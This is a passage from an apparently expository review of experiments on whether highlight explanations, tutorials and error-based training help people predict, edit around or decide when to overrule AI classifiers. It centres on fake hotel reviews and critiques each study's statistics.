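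Twelve people are too few to show how common any of this is. Seven of them relied on memorised words, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 85%. The fixed sentence also required people to give a reason each time, and those with guidelines had ready-made ones, so the reasons people gave may not have decided their answers. There is stronger evidence that people were confused about why words matter, since all twelve expressed this confusion and crowdworkers in the large experiments made the same complaint.

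### Editing reviews to change a model's confidence

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, directly tested what participants knew about the model. They used the same kind of hotel reviews but did not ask participants which were fake. Participants first guessed how a model would classify a review, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its answer or change that answer.

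During training, participants guessed first and then saw the model's answer, its confidence and the highlights, all of which updated as they edited the text. The edits had to preserve the guest's experience of the hotel, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about rude staff. The test items had no highlights, but participants could still edit the text and see the model's confidence change.

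Each participant had 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. Arora and colleagues mixed them because participants in an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal, who studied 16 examples with explanations before the test began, found it hard to retain what they had learned. None of the five kinds of explanation in that experiment clearly helped people predict a text classifier's answers.

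The 173 participants formed seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with a linear classifier and five with BERT. Besides LIME, Arora and colleagues tried integrated gradients, a method that measures how the model's output responds to each word as the input changes from a blank starting point to the real text. They also trained a linear "student" model to imitate BERT's answers on 13,700 extra hotel reviews, and it matched BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw highlights based on the student's word weights, and another saw the same highlights plus a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each answer.

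| Model and help during training | Correct guesses of the model's answer (%) | Fall in the model's confidence at test (points) | Answers changed at test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no highlights | 53.1 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| BERT, no highlights | 57.1 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
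| BERT, student's weights | 60.5 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

No kind of highlight significantly improved people's guesses, though modest improvements remain possible. For the linear classifier, the 95% interval for the effect runs from 2.1 points worse to 6.7 points better. People guessed only a little better than chance, although they had edited each review about seven times on average and seen how the model responded. Even the linear classifier, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret, was hard to predict.

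When people could see highlights from the linear classifier's own weights, they changed the model's answer on 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% without highlights. Most of this advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed. The estimated benefit at test was 2.9 points of confidence, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0. Arora and colleagues call this significant at the 5% level in their text, but the interval includes zero and their table marks it as significant only at the 10% level.

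For BERT, neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped at test. People did use LIME's highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time, a higher share than with any other method. But editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student's weights. People who train with LIME highlights may therefore learn to look at words that aren't worth remembering.

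Only the student model's word list clearly helped. People who had seen it lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the group without highlights, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9. The student's highlights without the list had a smaller effect, 5.0 points, that was not significant at the 5% level. About a fifth of people's edits involved words from the list, both in training and at test. Some of those edits would have happened anyway, but people evidently remembered and used some of the words.

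However, the same group guessed BERT's answers no better than people without highlights. They knew some words that would push its confidence up or down, but not how those words would add up in a given review. Arora and colleagues expected something like this, and argue that editing is the better test because it can detect partial knowledge that guessing misses. I think the partial knowledge it detected here was of cue words, learned from a global list rather than from the highlights on individual reviews.

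None of this shows that people got better at recognising fake reviews. Replacing "My husband and I" with "We" can change the model's answer without changing whether the writer stayed at the hotel.

### What people retain from incorrect explanations

If people can remember associations they don't understand, they might also remember false ones. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested what people retain after seeing incorrect explanations. Participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, and the explanations were short passages written by GPT-4o, a language model, rather than highlights on text.

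The 160 participants first classified six images alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of support, and finally six without support. The AI's classification was correct every time, but in the group with incorrect explanations, GPT-4o's justification attributed features visible in the photograph to the wrong style.

| Support for the twelve images | Accuracy afterwards, without help (%) | Change since the first six images (points) | Score for describing the styles (%) |
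|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | −2.9 | 57.2 |
| Classification only | 65.4 | 13.8 | 62.4 |
| Classification and correct explanation | 72.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 |
| Classification and incorrect explanation | 63.3 | 11.2 | 54.6 |

Spitzer and colleagues' data don't really support their conclusion that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task. People with incorrect explanations did 9.2 points worse afterwards than people with correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085), and the group with correct explanations had started out ahead. The gap in improvement was only 2.5 points.

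Spitzer and colleagues also point out that accuracy fell when the AI's help ended, which was to be expected because people had just lost a source of correct answers. Compared with the group that never had help, accuracy fell 13.1 points more among people who had seen incorrect explanations and 12.9 points more among those who had help without explanations, which is practically the same.

The evidence for an effect on reasoning is somewhat stronger. At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 7.8 points lower than people who had seen only the classifications (p = 0.046 after correction). They did not score significantly lower than people who had seen correct explanations or had no AI support.

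People apparently learned to classify buildings mainly by seeing images labeled with the correct answers. Correct explanations did not measurably increase the improvement, and incorrect ones reduced it only slightly. The same could be true of highlighted examples in a hotel-review tutorial, since participants there also see the correct answer each time. Explanations may affect what people can say about the task more than how well they do it.

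Spitzer and colleagues did not test incorrect classifications, which may be more harmful. They cite a 2023 medical diagnosis experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which people adopted a faulty AI's errors and became worse at the task themselves.

### Should training explain why a word matters?

Lai and colleagues concluded from the participants' confusion that tutorials should explain why a feature is useful. One argument for this is that people will otherwise come up with their own reasons, which may be worse. Knowing the reason can also help people recognise when to ignore a cue. Someone who has only memorised that "Chicago" is suspicious has no basis for making an exception, but someone who knows why it is suspicious might not hold it against a reviewer who also names the street.

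Some evidence suggests that the content of an explanation affects what people learn. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to choose exercises for fictional characters, again without any highlighted text. In one example, a 62-year-old woman wants more muscle and more flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates. A contrastive explanation started from resistance training, the answer many people would give, and explained only why Pilates was better for flexibility. A statistical model predicted people's likely answer, and a language model turned the difference into prose.

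These contrastive explanations improved people's independent skill significantly more than ordinary ones, without making their decisions less accurate. They also improved skill more than explanations that used a randomly chosen alternative as the contrast, though this difference was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning.

A tutorial on hotel reviews could borrow this idea. Many readers probably take the name of the city as a sign that the writer was there, so the explanation could begin with that belief and say why it misleads. But someone has to know the right reason. Buçinca and colleagues knew what made an answer right in the exercise task because they had designed the scoring rule for the best exercise with an expert. In a discovery task like detecting fake reviews, the model supplies only an association. A language model can always write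 a reason for that association, which may sound good but be wrong.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) show in *Literature Meets Data* that plausibility is a weak guide to whether a rule works. They asked 30 people with graduate degrees in the social sciences to rate rules for recognising fake hotel reviews. Rules written by Google's NotebookLM, a tool that works from documents, scored 3.65 out of 5 for plausibility. But GPT-4o-mini was right only 53% of the time when it used these rules on reviews from other cities and websites, compared with 55% without any rules. A tutorial writer who chose rules because they sounded sensible could easily have taught these.

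In Liu and colleagues' own method, a language model proposes rules from labelled examples, tests them on further examples and writes new ones when they fail. It also revises the rules using summaries of earlier research. One such rule is that genuine reviews tend to mix praise and complaint, as in "The location was fantastic, but the air conditioning was broken". With these rules, GPT-4o-mini was right on 78% of the reviews from other cities and websites. The experts also rated the rules more plausible, at 4.21, than NotebookLM's, so plausibility is some indication of a rule's quality. Checking rules against data seems a better safeguard than leaving reasons out, though a rule can predict well and still give the wrong cause.

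People benefited from the rules too. Liu and colleagues recruited 60 participants and gave some of them three rules to use while they judged 14 texts each. Accuracy on hotel reviews was 64.6% with the rules and 57.1% without (p = 0.04). In a second task, distinguishing stories by people from stories by a language model, accuracy was 73.1% with the rules and 58.9% without. Everyone who had the rules called them helpful. But the rules stayed available throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would remember, or whether they would do better than the people who read Lai and colleagues' guidelines once and then had to work without them.

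## Does seeing the model's mistakes teach people when to overrule it?

The model classified all ten reviews in Lai and colleagues' tutorials correctly, so the tutorials never showed participants a convincing set of red words on a genuine review. This was accidental but likely, because the examples came from the training data, on which the model was more accurate than the 86.3% it achieved on the test reviews. Even at 86.3% accuracy, it would classify ten reviews in a row correctly 23% of the time. In the prediction phase, though, the model was wrong on nearly three of each person's 20 reviews.

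Other researchers have since deliberately included the model's mistakes in participants' training. Their experiments provide little evidence that people learn which answers to overrule, and some suggest that people just come to trust the model less.

### Selective and general distrust

In a hypothetical example, a model is right on 80 of 100 hotel reviews, and two people each overrule it 20 times. One overrules it at random, having learned only that it makes mistakes, while the other has learned something about where the mistakes are.

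| | General distrust | Selective distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overruled | 16 | 5 |
| Wrong answers overruled | 4 | 15 |
| Agreement when the model is right (%) | 80 | 94 |
| Agreement when the model is wrong (%) | 80 | 25 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 90 |

Each review is either genuine or deceptive, so overruling the model always turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The first person therefore makes 80 − 16 + 4 = 68 correct decisions, and the second makes 80 − 5 + 15 = 90.

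Both people agree with the model 80% of the time, so overall agreement can't tell them apart. Measuring overreliance can mislead too. Someone who accepted every answer would go along with all 20 errors, while the person with general distrust goes along with only 16. That looks like an improvement, but this person is 12 points less accurate than someone who never overrules the model. To be more accurate than the model, a person needs more than half of their overrulings to be of errors, when only a fifth of the model's answers are errors. This is harder still on questions with four options, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one.

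### Choosing examples that mark the weak spots

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) presents a way to teach people when to distrust a model. The best rule is to let the model answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the person is. If a program has a set of questions with known answers and an estimate of how often people get each one right, it can work out the best decision for each question. It then has to find a few questions that will teach people the rule.

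This requires a theory of how people learn. Mozannar and colleagues assume that people handle a new question by recalling similar ones, an idea from cognitive science. Each teaching example $i$ carries a lesson ("defer" or "don't defer") and a threshold $\gamma_i$, which sets how similar a new question must be for the lesson to apply. For a new question $z$, the relevant examples are

$$B(z) = \{\, i : K(z, z_i) > \gamma_i \,\}$$

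where $K$ measures similarity. If the relevant examples carry different lessons, the more similar ones have more weight. If there are none, the person falls back on old habits, such as deferring whenever they feel unsure.

The program builds the teaching set one example at a time. At each step it tries every question with every possible threshold, computes how many errors such a learner would then make, and keeps the combination that leaves the fewest. In the strictest version, all questions within the threshold must have the same best decision. The learner's errors after $m$ examples then satisfy

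$$L(D_m) \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) L(D^*) + \tfrac{1}{e}\, L(\varnothing)$$

where $L(\varnothing)$ is the number of errors without teaching and $L(D^*)$ is the number after the best possible set of $m$ examples. If old habits led to 40 errors and the ideal set would cut them to 20, the program's set would leave no more than about 27. SP-LIME comes with the same kind of guarantee, but takes no account of whether the model is right.

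The guarantee applies to an imaginary learner, and the method needs a good deal of information about that learner. In simulations with 30 teaching examples and a looser version of the method, the learner's final accuracy was 6.4 points below that of ideal deferral. The gap was 13.5 points when the program lacked information about which questions the learner could answer, and 16.7 points with no teaching. Most of the benefit therefore depended on having that information.

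Real people go through four steps with each example. They answer the question, then find out whether they and the AI were right. Next they see ten words typical of the region where the lesson applies, and two contrasting questions with LIME highlights, one just inside that region and one just outside it. Finally, they write down a rule in their own words. One person wrote, "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers, but not on geology or geography". These steps all come before the test, whereas some other tools show similar past cases beside each decision.

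### A test with a simulated model

Mozannar and colleagues tried the method on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia passages. They first examined one of the best real models for this task but found only a few small regions of error, so they simulated an AI for the experiment. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

The experiment had 150 participants from Mechanical Turk, 50 in each of three groups. The first group learned from nine examples chosen by the new method. The second group had 18 examples chosen with LIME, as in Lai and colleagues' tutorials, and saw highlights on all of them. People in this group answered the first nine questions, got feedback and wrote down lessons, but saw no contrasting questions. The third group received no teaching.

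For each of the 15 test questions, participants either answered it themselves or pressed a button to let the AI answer. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. The two taught groups could reread their own rules but could not see the AI's answer or any highlights. The untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

The scores below are percentages, with partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages.

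| | New method | LIME examples | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Questions left to the AI | 55.2 | 45.4 | 48.9 |
| Left to the AI when it was right | 60 | 47 | 61 |
| Left to the AI when it was wrong | 51 | 44 | 39 |

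People taught with the new method were only slightly selective, deferring on 60% of the questions the AI would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong. The AI was right on 50.7% (95% interval ±4.7 points) of the questions they left to it, which is not clearly better than the 46.7% expected from deferring at random. They did much better than the other groups on the questions they answered themselves. They may have become better at recognising questions they could answer, which is useful but different from knowing where the AI fails.

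The group trained with LIME examples was barely selective about when to overrule the AI. Its training was the most like Lai and colleagues' tutorials. The AI's errors followed a far simpler pattern than errors on hotel reviews probably do, yet only 14 of the 50 people in this group wrote accurate rules about the AI's topics, compared with 25 of the 50 in the new method's group.

In the new method's group, people who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8%, and those who wrote inaccurate ones scored 53.5%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that drawing the right lesson improves performance, but more careful people may have both written better rules and answered more questions correctly. Even people with accurate rules deferred to the AI on nearly half of the questions it would get wrong, which means many didn't follow their own rules.

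The effect of teaching alone is unknown, because there was no group that got neither teaching nor the AI's answer. The untaught group also had an advantage when deferring, since people who had already worked out an answer and saw that the AI agreed could defer to save effort.

### Giving people the rules in words

Half of the participants had failed to find the right rule, so a natural next step was to write the rules for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built IntegrAI, a program that does this. It uses records of people's decisions with and without a model to find groups of similar items on which people rely on the model too much or too little. A language model then describes each group. The program looks for items outside the group that fit the description and items in the group that fit it badly,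 then prompts the language model for a better description. In one example, the description "highway during the night" also fitted busy roads, so the language model changed it to an uncongested highway at night.

In each lesson, people judge an item from the group and get feedback. They then read a description of the group, the accuracy of people and of the model on its items, and advice on whether to use the model for them. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

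Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people per condition. In one, an image model helped people spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model, which also explained each answer in one sentence. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
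|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with the model, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with the model, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| No lessons, but advice on each item about using the model | 81.4 | 69.8 |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points on traffic lights (p = 0.042 after correction) and had no effect on exam questions. On traffic lights, people used the model's answer more often after the lessons, on 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%, so the lessons had taught them more than to distrust the model.

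It is less clear that the main group learned the rules. Another group practised with feedback on examples from a different method, without reading any descriptions, and reached 80.4%. Because this group did not significantly beat people without lessons, Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the main group's gain came from more than familiarity with the task. But the two trained groups differ by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice could account for much of the gain.

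Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons failed on exam questions. A pattern of failure is worth teaching, they argue, if it covers many of the model's errors and the model errs often enough within it. For a group of questions $G$, they define

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in } G}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in } G}{\text{right answers in } G}$$

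and require an error ratio of at least 0.5. GPT-3.5 had such patterns. On the mathematics questions every subject qualified, and on the health questions two subjects covered 36.7% of the errors. IntegrAI, however, did not reliably recover these patterns. Asking a language model to describe what the wrongly answered questions had in common came closer.

Stringham and colleagues also measured success differently, by asking people to predict whether the model would get a question right. Teaching improved these predictions but did not make people more accurate when working with the model, perhaps because people can know that a model is unreliable on algebra without being able to solve the problems themselves.

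At the threshold error ratio of 0.5, the model is wrong on one question in three. A person who follows the rule "don't use the model for these" therefore gains only if they can answer more than two thirds of the questions correctly alone. But people working alone on Mozannar and colleagues' exam questions averaged 52.8%.

Better models may also have fewer error patterns to teach. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups that met the threshold, covering 37.6% of its errors. The more accurate GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%, so a person who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no guidance on almost nine tenths of the model's errors. Both models are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such problems.

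### Debugging the highlights

None of these tests had highlights on screen while people made their decisions. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) used the hotel reviews again and kept the highlights throughout. Its 234 participants read Lai and colleagues' guidelines and then judged ten reviews. For each review, they answered alone, saw BERT's answer with LIME highlights, and then gave a final answer. After eight further reviews, they judged another ten in the same way. BERT was right on eight of the ten reviews in each set.

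For three of the four groups, the eight reviews in the middle were a debugging exercise. People said whether the AI's answer was right and corrected any word colours they thought were wrong. They then saw whether the AI had been right and which corrections they had missed. He, Bharos and Gadiraju had prepared the "correct" colours by hand from the guidelines. One group saw the reviews in random order, one saw the AI's best work first, and one saw its worst work first. The control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

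The AI was wrong on half of the debugging reviews. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones came with informative highlights, which helped a reader of the guidelines find the correct answer. The exercise could therefore teach people that answers can be wrong and highlights can be unhelpful, but people couldn't judge whether an answer was right by whether its highlights were informative. A warning about unfamiliar data at least identifies which items to doubt.

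The extended version of *To Err Is AI!* reports two measures that can separate selective from general distrust: how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people whose first answer was right kept it when the AI was wrong. Both kinds of distrust should make people keep their right answers more often when the AI is wrong, but only general distrust should also make them switch to the AI's right answers less often. The figures are percentages for the three debugging groups combined.

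| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67 | 63 |
| Agreement with the AI | 68 | 66 |
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 38 | 30 |
| Kept their own right answer | 64 | 61 |

People became less willing to accept good advice and no better at resisting bad advice. The first two rows lead to the same conclusion, because with two possible answers and an AI that is right on exactly 80% of reviews, accuracy and agreement determine how often people agreed with right and wrong advice. Agreement with right advice fell from about 72% to 68%, while agreement with wrong advice went from about 53% to 58%. The published figures are rounded, so the second change could be anything from zero to a 10-point rise.

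People who saw the AI's worst work first came closest to distrusting it in general. They switched to its right answers 29% of the time, down from 43%, and kept their own right answers 61% of the time, up from 59%. Although the three orders of showing the AI's work did not differ significantly, He, Bharos and Gadiraju warn against giving people a bad first impression.

Debugging may not have caused any of these changes. The changes from the first set to the second did not differ significantly across the four groups, including the control group. People spent about 51 minutes on the study, so those in the debugging groups might have become less accurate just because they were tired.

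The debugging exercise also addressed the wrong problem, because participants already trusted the AI too little. Before the exercise, they thought it was right on about 6.0 of the ten reviews, when it was right on eight. Accepting every answer would have given them 80% accuracy. The exercise showed them eight reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Afterwards, their estimate was 5.9.

### Errors and willingness to use a tool

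A more recent experiment with generative AI suggests that people notice how many errors a tool makes more readily than on which tasks it makes them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. Each person saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

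People bid an average of 27 cents to use the tool after seeing one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as they had just seen, and cared only about their average winnings, a use would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. These estimates are rough because success also depended on the instructions people wrote. Still, bids were well below the estimate after one failure, and they fell by only 6 cents between one failure and five, while the estimate fell by 20.

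People bid an average of 23 cents after seeing the tool fail on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on hard ones, not a significant difference. But an average bid mainly measures general distrust. Someone who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams might sensibly bid less for easy ones and more for hard ones, and these changes could cancel out in the average. Anthis and colleagues propose further experiments that vary how easily people can learn the pattern of errors.

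### Showing people their own mistakes

Whether to overrule a model depends on a person's own ability as well as the model's. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial meant to correct people's estimates of their own ability. The 249 participants read short passages and answered four-option questions about the reasoning in them. For each question, they answered alone, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final answer. After a first set of six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

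Participants then answered four more questions. After each one, people in the tutorial groups saw the correct answer and, if they had chosen wrongly, a handwritten explanation of why their choice was wrong and the correct one right. The AI was wrong on two of the four, so the tutorial also showed people its mistakes. The other participants received no feedback. Everyone then answered another six questions. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

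Among people who had the tutorial, 37 had underrated their first score and 50 had overrated it. The figures are percentages.

| | Underrated, before | Underrated, after | Overrated, before | Overrated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73 | 55 | 46 | 51 |
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 68 | 45 | 24 | 36 |
| Kept their own right answer | 72 | 30 | 29 | 52 |

The tutorial appears to have helped people who overestimated themselves and harmed those who underestimated themselves. The harm was statistically significant, but the benefit did not meet the stricter threshold that He, Kuiper and Gadiraju used because they were testing several hypotheses. They suggest that people who had underestimated themselves became overconfident, or lost faith in the AI after seeing it fail.

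Luck is a simpler explanation for much of this pattern. People who underrate their score have often scored unusually well, and a score on six questions is mostly luck. Even if everyone had a 57% chance of answering each question correctly, which is about the average accuracy in the study, scores would have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. People with a lucky score usually score closer to average the next time, with or without a tutorial in between, and both groups did move toward the average. Dividing the people who had no tutorial in the same way would show whether their scores moved as much.

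The same problem affects the finding that the tutorial made people's estimates of their own scores more accurate. The average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but the average excludes everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the rest had more room to improve than to get worse. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju also report a strong negative correlation (−0.77) between changes in self-assessment and changes in accuracy among people who had overrated themselves. They define self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual one, so a rise in accuracy lowers it even if the person's estimate stays the same.

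A more reliable part of the experiment compares all four combinations of tutorial and highlights, which Lai and colleagues' experiments did not do. Half of the participants with a tutorial and half of those without one saw highlights on the five phrases to which the AI's model gave the most attention. On the final six questions, neither the tutorial nor the highlights had a significant effect on accuracy, and there was no sign that one changed the effect of the other (p = 0.82). Only 28% of the people who saw the highlights rated them helpful.

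However, with about 62 people per group and six questions each, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the effect of highlights only if the tutorial changed it by at least about 15 points. The highlights were also unsigned, and unsigned highlights did not help trained people in Lai and colleagues' second experiment.

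## Why would highlights depend on what the reader already knows?

In theory, people might struggle to learn which answers to overrule because highlights don't contain information about whether an answer is right. They come from the model, so they contain information only about how it reached its answer. To judge whether the answer is right, readers have to compare the highlighted words with something they already know. Chacha Chen and colleagues developed this idea into a formal argument about task intuition, meaning a person's existing beliefs about which features matter in a task and in which direction.

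### The true rule, the model and its errors

The argument involves three functions. For a text $x$, the true rule $f$ gives the correct answer, the model $g$ gives the prediction, and the error indicator $z$ records whether the two differ:

$$z(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq g(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For instance, $z(x)$ is 1 if the model calls a fake review genuine. People have their own version of each function, because they can guess the correct answer, the model's answer, or whether the model is wrong. Chacha Chen and colleagues treat understanding as the match between these guesses and the real values. They reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people, and every behavioural measure they found concerned one of the three functions.

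When there are only two possible answers, someone who sees the model's prediction and knows whether it is wrong also knows the correct answer. A person who sees every prediction can therefore be more accurate than the model only by catching some of its errors.

In a pure emulation task, the reader already knows $f$. Someone who can tell that an article is about sport doesn't need highlights to see that the model was wrong to label it politics. Highlights may still help a developer work out what went wrong and which other articles the model will mislabel, since that requires knowing $g$ across many texts. For a single decision, highlights matter more in discovery tasks, where readers don't know $f$ well.

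### Two theorems and an alien

Theorem 1 applies when the interface hides the prediction. An explanation calculated from $g$ can then help people guess what the model will answer, even if they know nothing about the task. Chacha Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. To the alien, "basketball" is a meaningless string of symbols. But if it sees "basketball" highlighted in articles that the model labels as sport, it can learn to expect that label when the word appears again, still without knowing what sport is.

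Theorem 2 applies when the interface shows the prediction. An explanation calculated from $g$ alone then can't improve anyone's knowledge of $f$ or $z$ beyond what the prediction provides. If $e$ is the explanation,

$$P\bigl(f(x) \mid x, g, e\bigr) = P\bigl(f(x) \mid x, g\bigr)$$

Anyone with the text and the model could compute the explanation, so seeing it doesn't change the probability of any answer. Suppose the model labels an article as sport, but the article is about a politician who once played basketball. The highlight on "basketball" looks the same to the alien as it would in a match report. The alien's best strategy is to accept every prediction, which makes it exactly as accurate as the model.

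A corollary follows: in a discovery task, complementary performance is impossible unless people have some task intuition.

The corollary still allows people with no intuition to do better with highlights than without them. For example, an alien judging hotel reviews could infer the model's answer from the colours and adopt it.

### How knowledge can expose an error

Chacha Chen and colleagues describe two intuitions that could help a reader catch an error. The first is about relevance, or whether a feature should count at all. A judge might distrust a prediction that a defendant will reoffend if it relied on the defendant's race. The second is about mechanism, or whether a feature shifts the prediction in the right direction. The judge might accept that education is relevant but object if the model treated more education as a sign of reoffending. Similarly, a reader who knows that real guests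 describe their rooms could object if "bathroom" were highlighted in red as a sign that a hotel review is fake.

Highlights can prompt readers to use knowledge that they wouldn't otherwise have used. A reader might not think about the word "bathroom" until it appears in red, and noticing it can help with the review on screen. Highlights might also help readers learn something new, such as why invented reviews name the city so often. That would help with later reviews, but readers would have to work out the reason from a coloured word, which participants in Lai and colleagues' think-aloud study struggled to do.

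Intuition can easily mislead, as the word "Chicago" shows. Chacha Chen and colleagues first use it as an example of a word that people can tell is irrelevant, which should make them doubt the prediction. A few paragraphs later, they treat it as a real but counterintuitive clue. Readers who overrule the model because "Chicago" looks irrelevant will therefore often reject a correct answer. Chen and colleagues accept that intuitions can be wrong and that any benefit depends on how good those intuitions are.

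A short calculation shows how good they have to be. To beat the model on questions with two possible answers, a reader has to overrule more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose that the highlights look wrong on a share $a$ of the model's right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, and that the reader overrules the model each time. If the model's accuracy is $A$, the reader gains only if

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{A}{1 - A}$$

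For the linear classifier, which is 86.3% accurate, the ratio has to exceed 6.3. If its highlights look wrong on 10% of its right answers, they must look wrong on more than 63% of its errors for the reader to gain anything. For a model with 95% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 19. A reader's objections can therefore be better than chance and still lower accuracy, and this is more likely when the model is more accurate.

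### What the theorems assume

The theorems concern what people could know if they processed all the available information rationally. *Explanations are a Means to an End* takes this assumption further. Its first proposition is that a perfectly rational reader who has the text and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, however much they know about the task. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that people can't improve their best possible decision by adding information they could have computed from what they already had. If the text contains everything the model used, such a reader doesn't need the prediction either.

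So highlights don't help a reader who knows everything, and they add nothing to the prediction for a reader who knows nothing. They can help only readers in between, and the same paper describes two kinds. The first gets a blurred version of the information in the text, and may find it easier to learn how the highlights relate to the truth than how the whole text does. The second has the right beliefs but doesn't always act on them, and can compare the highlights with those beliefs to estimate whether the prediction is right. A reader with no beliefs about the task can't make this comparison and would need more direct information, such as the probability that the model is right.

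Highlights can also affect decisions by persuasion, because real people aren't ideal reasoners. In Lai and Tan's experiment, even highlights on random words raised accuracy, because people accepted more of the model's labels. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which limits what people can learn from an explanation but not how they react to it.

Chacha Chen and colleagues also assume that the model's answer is the best it could give, so that nothing inside the model could improve it. Even then, highlights can contain information that the label leaves out. If the red and green words in a review almost balance, the model probably came close to giving the other answer. Suppose that 75 of 100 reviews are clear cases, on which the model is right 95% of the time, and 25 are close calls, on which it is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 86.25%. Someone who takes over the close calls and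 gets 70% of them right would raise the total to

$$0.75 \times 95 + 0.25 \times 70 = 88.75\%$$

This person needs some skill at judging reviews but no opinion about any highlighted word. They also need to know that close calls are less reliable, which is knowledge about models rather than reviews. An alien who also knew this would still do best to accept the model's answers, because 60% accuracy is better than guessing.

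If the model were right on only 40% of the close calls, the assumption would fail, and the alien could gain by reversing those answers once it had seen enough correct answers to notice the pattern. Chacha Chen and colleagues define intuition broadly enough to include knowledge, so they could say that the alien had then acquired an intuition. This broad definition makes the corollary hard to refute, and close to the truism that nobody can beat a model without information that the model's answers lack. The corollary is useful in practice because it gives researchers a reason to find out what participants know before testing highlights on them.

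### Can people learn a model without knowing the task?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to Theorem 1. The researchers chose a task nobody has intuitions about and asked 200 people to guess how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. Each line contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap marked where to look, but its colours did not indicate the class. Participants practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then classified 20 more without feedback.

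In a study by Baer and colleagues, people guessed the AI's answer correctly 69.0% of the time when the heatmap marked exactly the right place, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers shifted the heatmap sideways for other groups. Accuracy was 62.5% when 85% of the heatmap was in the right place, and 54.4% when 70% was. People can therefore learn to predict a model from highlights without any knowledge of the task, if the highlights are accurate.

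However, only 14 of the 51 people with the fully accurate heatmap could describe the right pattern afterwards, and while some scored very well, others stayed near chance. The theorem concerns what a rational person can learn, which may be much more than most people learn from 20 examples. The experiment also didn't test whether people would overrule a mistaken model, because the simulated AI was always right.

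### Agreement with and without intuition

Chacha Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether the person in each of eight profiles earned more than $50,000 a year. The profiles gave only an age and a level of education. Participants saw a predicted label and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly counted more toward the prediction. The interface hid the meaning of the features from 106 participants, who saw numbers such as 0.85 and 0.13 for "feature A" and "feature B" instead of "Masters" and "25".

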